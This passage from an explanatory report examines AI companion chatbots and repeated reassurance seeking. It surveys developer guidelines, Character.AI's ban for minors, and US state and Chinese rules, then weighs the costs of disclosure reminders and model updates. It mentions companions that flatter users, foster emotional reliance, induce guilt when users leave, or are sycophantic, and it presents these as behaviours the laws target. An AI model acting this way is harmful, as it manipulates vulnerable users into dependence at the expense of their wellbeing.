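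### What developers ask of their own models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave, allows Claude to give emotional support but asks it to show that it cares about the user having other support too. The constitution accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. This is a good test for reassurance seeking, since someone who keeps asking for reassurance at two in the morning might well say the next day that they wished they had asked only once. But the test is hard to apply during the night, when they want an answer.

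Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has included guidance that the company's models should support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. This would rule out telling a lonely user that they need nobody else. It would help Marcus less, because his companion could answer his question all night without discouraging him from seeing anyone.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour, as Wang's results for both companies' models show. Companies that build companions on such models can add their own instructions and personas, which may conflict with the rule.

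Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s instead of redesigning it. It announced the change in October 2025, to take effect the following month, and limited them to two hours of chat a day in the meantime. It offered them other features, such as making stories with characters. The ban protects teenagers from whatever harm the chats were doing, but it removes any comfort they got from them, and it can't show whether a better-designed companion would have been safe.

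### What the laws cover

The first laws on companion chatbots addressed suicide risk and disclosure. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires providers to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that the New York law applies to users of all ages.

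California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a similar crisis protocol for all users, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human wherever a reasonable person might be misled. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

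JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require chatbots to remind users every three hours, whatever their age, that they are talking to AI. Connecticut and Washington require the reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

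Some newer laws also regulate how companions keep young users engaged. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes two that take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from prompting minors to return for emotional support, praising them excessively to prolong use, discouraging breaks, or encouraging them to rely only on the companion. Oregon's law covers guilt-inducing replies when a minor wants to leave, and variable rewards or affirmations meant to increase engagement.

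New York added a stricter law for minors, which takes effect the same day. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans 12 features, including flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. Fines can reach $25,000 per violation. Companies must check every user's age before offering these features, so adults who decline may also get the restricted version.

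California's second law, SB 1119, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the law. It also removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors and, from July 2027, requires independent child safety audits and a risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially changed companion (CalMatters, 2026).

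| Law | Crisis or disclosure rules | Rules on engagement or repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| New York companion law (November 2025) | Yes, for all users | None beyond the three-hour reminder |
| California SB 243 (January 2026) | Yes, for all users | Three-hour break reminder for known minors |
| Washington HB 2225 (January 2027) | Yes, for all users | Bans several ways of prolonging a minor's emotional attachment |
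| Oregon SB 1546 (January 2027) | Yes, for all users | Bans guilt at leaving and variable rewards, for minors; break reminders every three hours |
| New York minors' law (January 2027) | Bans content that promotes self-harm, and claims to be human | Bans flattery, emotional prompting and long-term use of personal details |
| California SB 1119 (main duties from July 2027) | Alerts to parents about self-harm | Time limits, risk assessments and audits, for minors |

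None of these laws would help the woman with the email much. She is an adult, she wasn't suicidal, and her conversations were far too short to trigger a reminder. Washington's law would give even a teenager in her position limited help, because a companion that only answers questions hasn't prompted anyone to return.

New York's law for minors could make repeated questions harder to detect. It bars a companion from using personal details that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session. If a teenager asked about a headache, closed the app and asked again an hour later, the companion might have to treat the question as new. But the rule would also help by stopping software from storing a fear as a fact, as Owen's companion did with Ruth's silence. Lawmakers may not have intended either effect. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)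 quotes Gluck's concern that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

California's audits could be more useful here because auditors can examine whole conversations, though they will find a reassurance habit only if they look for one. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Gluck contrasts California's system of assessment and testing with New York's list of broad prohibitions.

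China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025 that address dependence among adults as well. The rules would require companies to watch for signs of dependence and step in, to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and not to design products to replace human contact. The duty to watch for dependence is the closest of all these measures to what clinicians want, but it would also require companies to monitor users' emotions closely, which would intrude on their privacy.

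### Reminders that nobody is there

Most of the American laws require some notice that a companion isn't human. Critics argue that these notices may hurt the people lawmakers most want to protect. Someone who talks to a companion every night usually knows it is software. If they have nobody else, a notice that appears while they are upset may only remind them how alone they are, as just using Replika did for one person in Guingrich and Graziano's survey.

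In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot still felt less lonely afterwards. This is somewhat reassuring, but those participants had only just started using the companion, and most were probably not isolated. A notice at the start of a conversation seems less likely to hurt than one that interrupts a confession. JCOTS suggests a label that stays visible throughout, which would at least avoid the interruption.

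Reminders that the companion is a machine were always unlikely to reduce anxiety much. Marcus wants to know whether he has a tumour, and the reminder gives him no reason to stop asking. He might even trust a machine's answer more than his sister's.

### What the remedies could cost

A companion that declines to reassure users will sometimes refuse someone who has nowhere else to go or is too afraid of being a burden to ask anyone else. The podcast quotes a person from the paper by Golden and Aboujaoude who said that without AI, "I'd be asking my parents a hundred times a day". If the chatbot stopped answering, that person might ask their parents instead. This is a good reason for a companion to decline the request for reassurance but continue the conversation.

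Companies' software will also misjudge some reasonable questions. Suppose 100 people ask about the same symptom for the third time in an evening, and each has something new to report. If the software recognises the new information 95% of the time, it will tell five of them that nothing has changed, and one of those five could be seriously ill. People whose doctors have dismissed real symptoms as anxiety may also be angry to hear the same from a chatbot. A companion could reduce the risk by asking whether anything has changed before it mentions the repeated questions, though a very anxious person might then search for a change to report.

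Changing an existing companion can cause distress too. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates. In the first, in February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In the second, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model with GPT-5, which reportedly made it colder and less sycophantic.

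Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT's. Many users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on ChatGPT's also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The study measured language, not anxiety or depression, and people who post on these forums are probably more attached than most users. Some of the anger may also have been about losing a paid feature or getting a worse product. But both updates resembled changes that critics of companion chatbots recommend. One followed an Italian regulator's effort to protect children, but it also took away something that adults in other countries valued. The other reduced flattery that had been part of a relationship for some people.

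New York's law for minors could produce similar reactions in January 2027, when companions will have to stop calling themselves a teenager's friend. Companies could warn users in advance and make the change gradually. The Harvard study can't show how much a warning would help. Users reacted more mildly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had announced beforehand, than to Replika's change, but Replika's users also tended to have more intimate relationships to lose.
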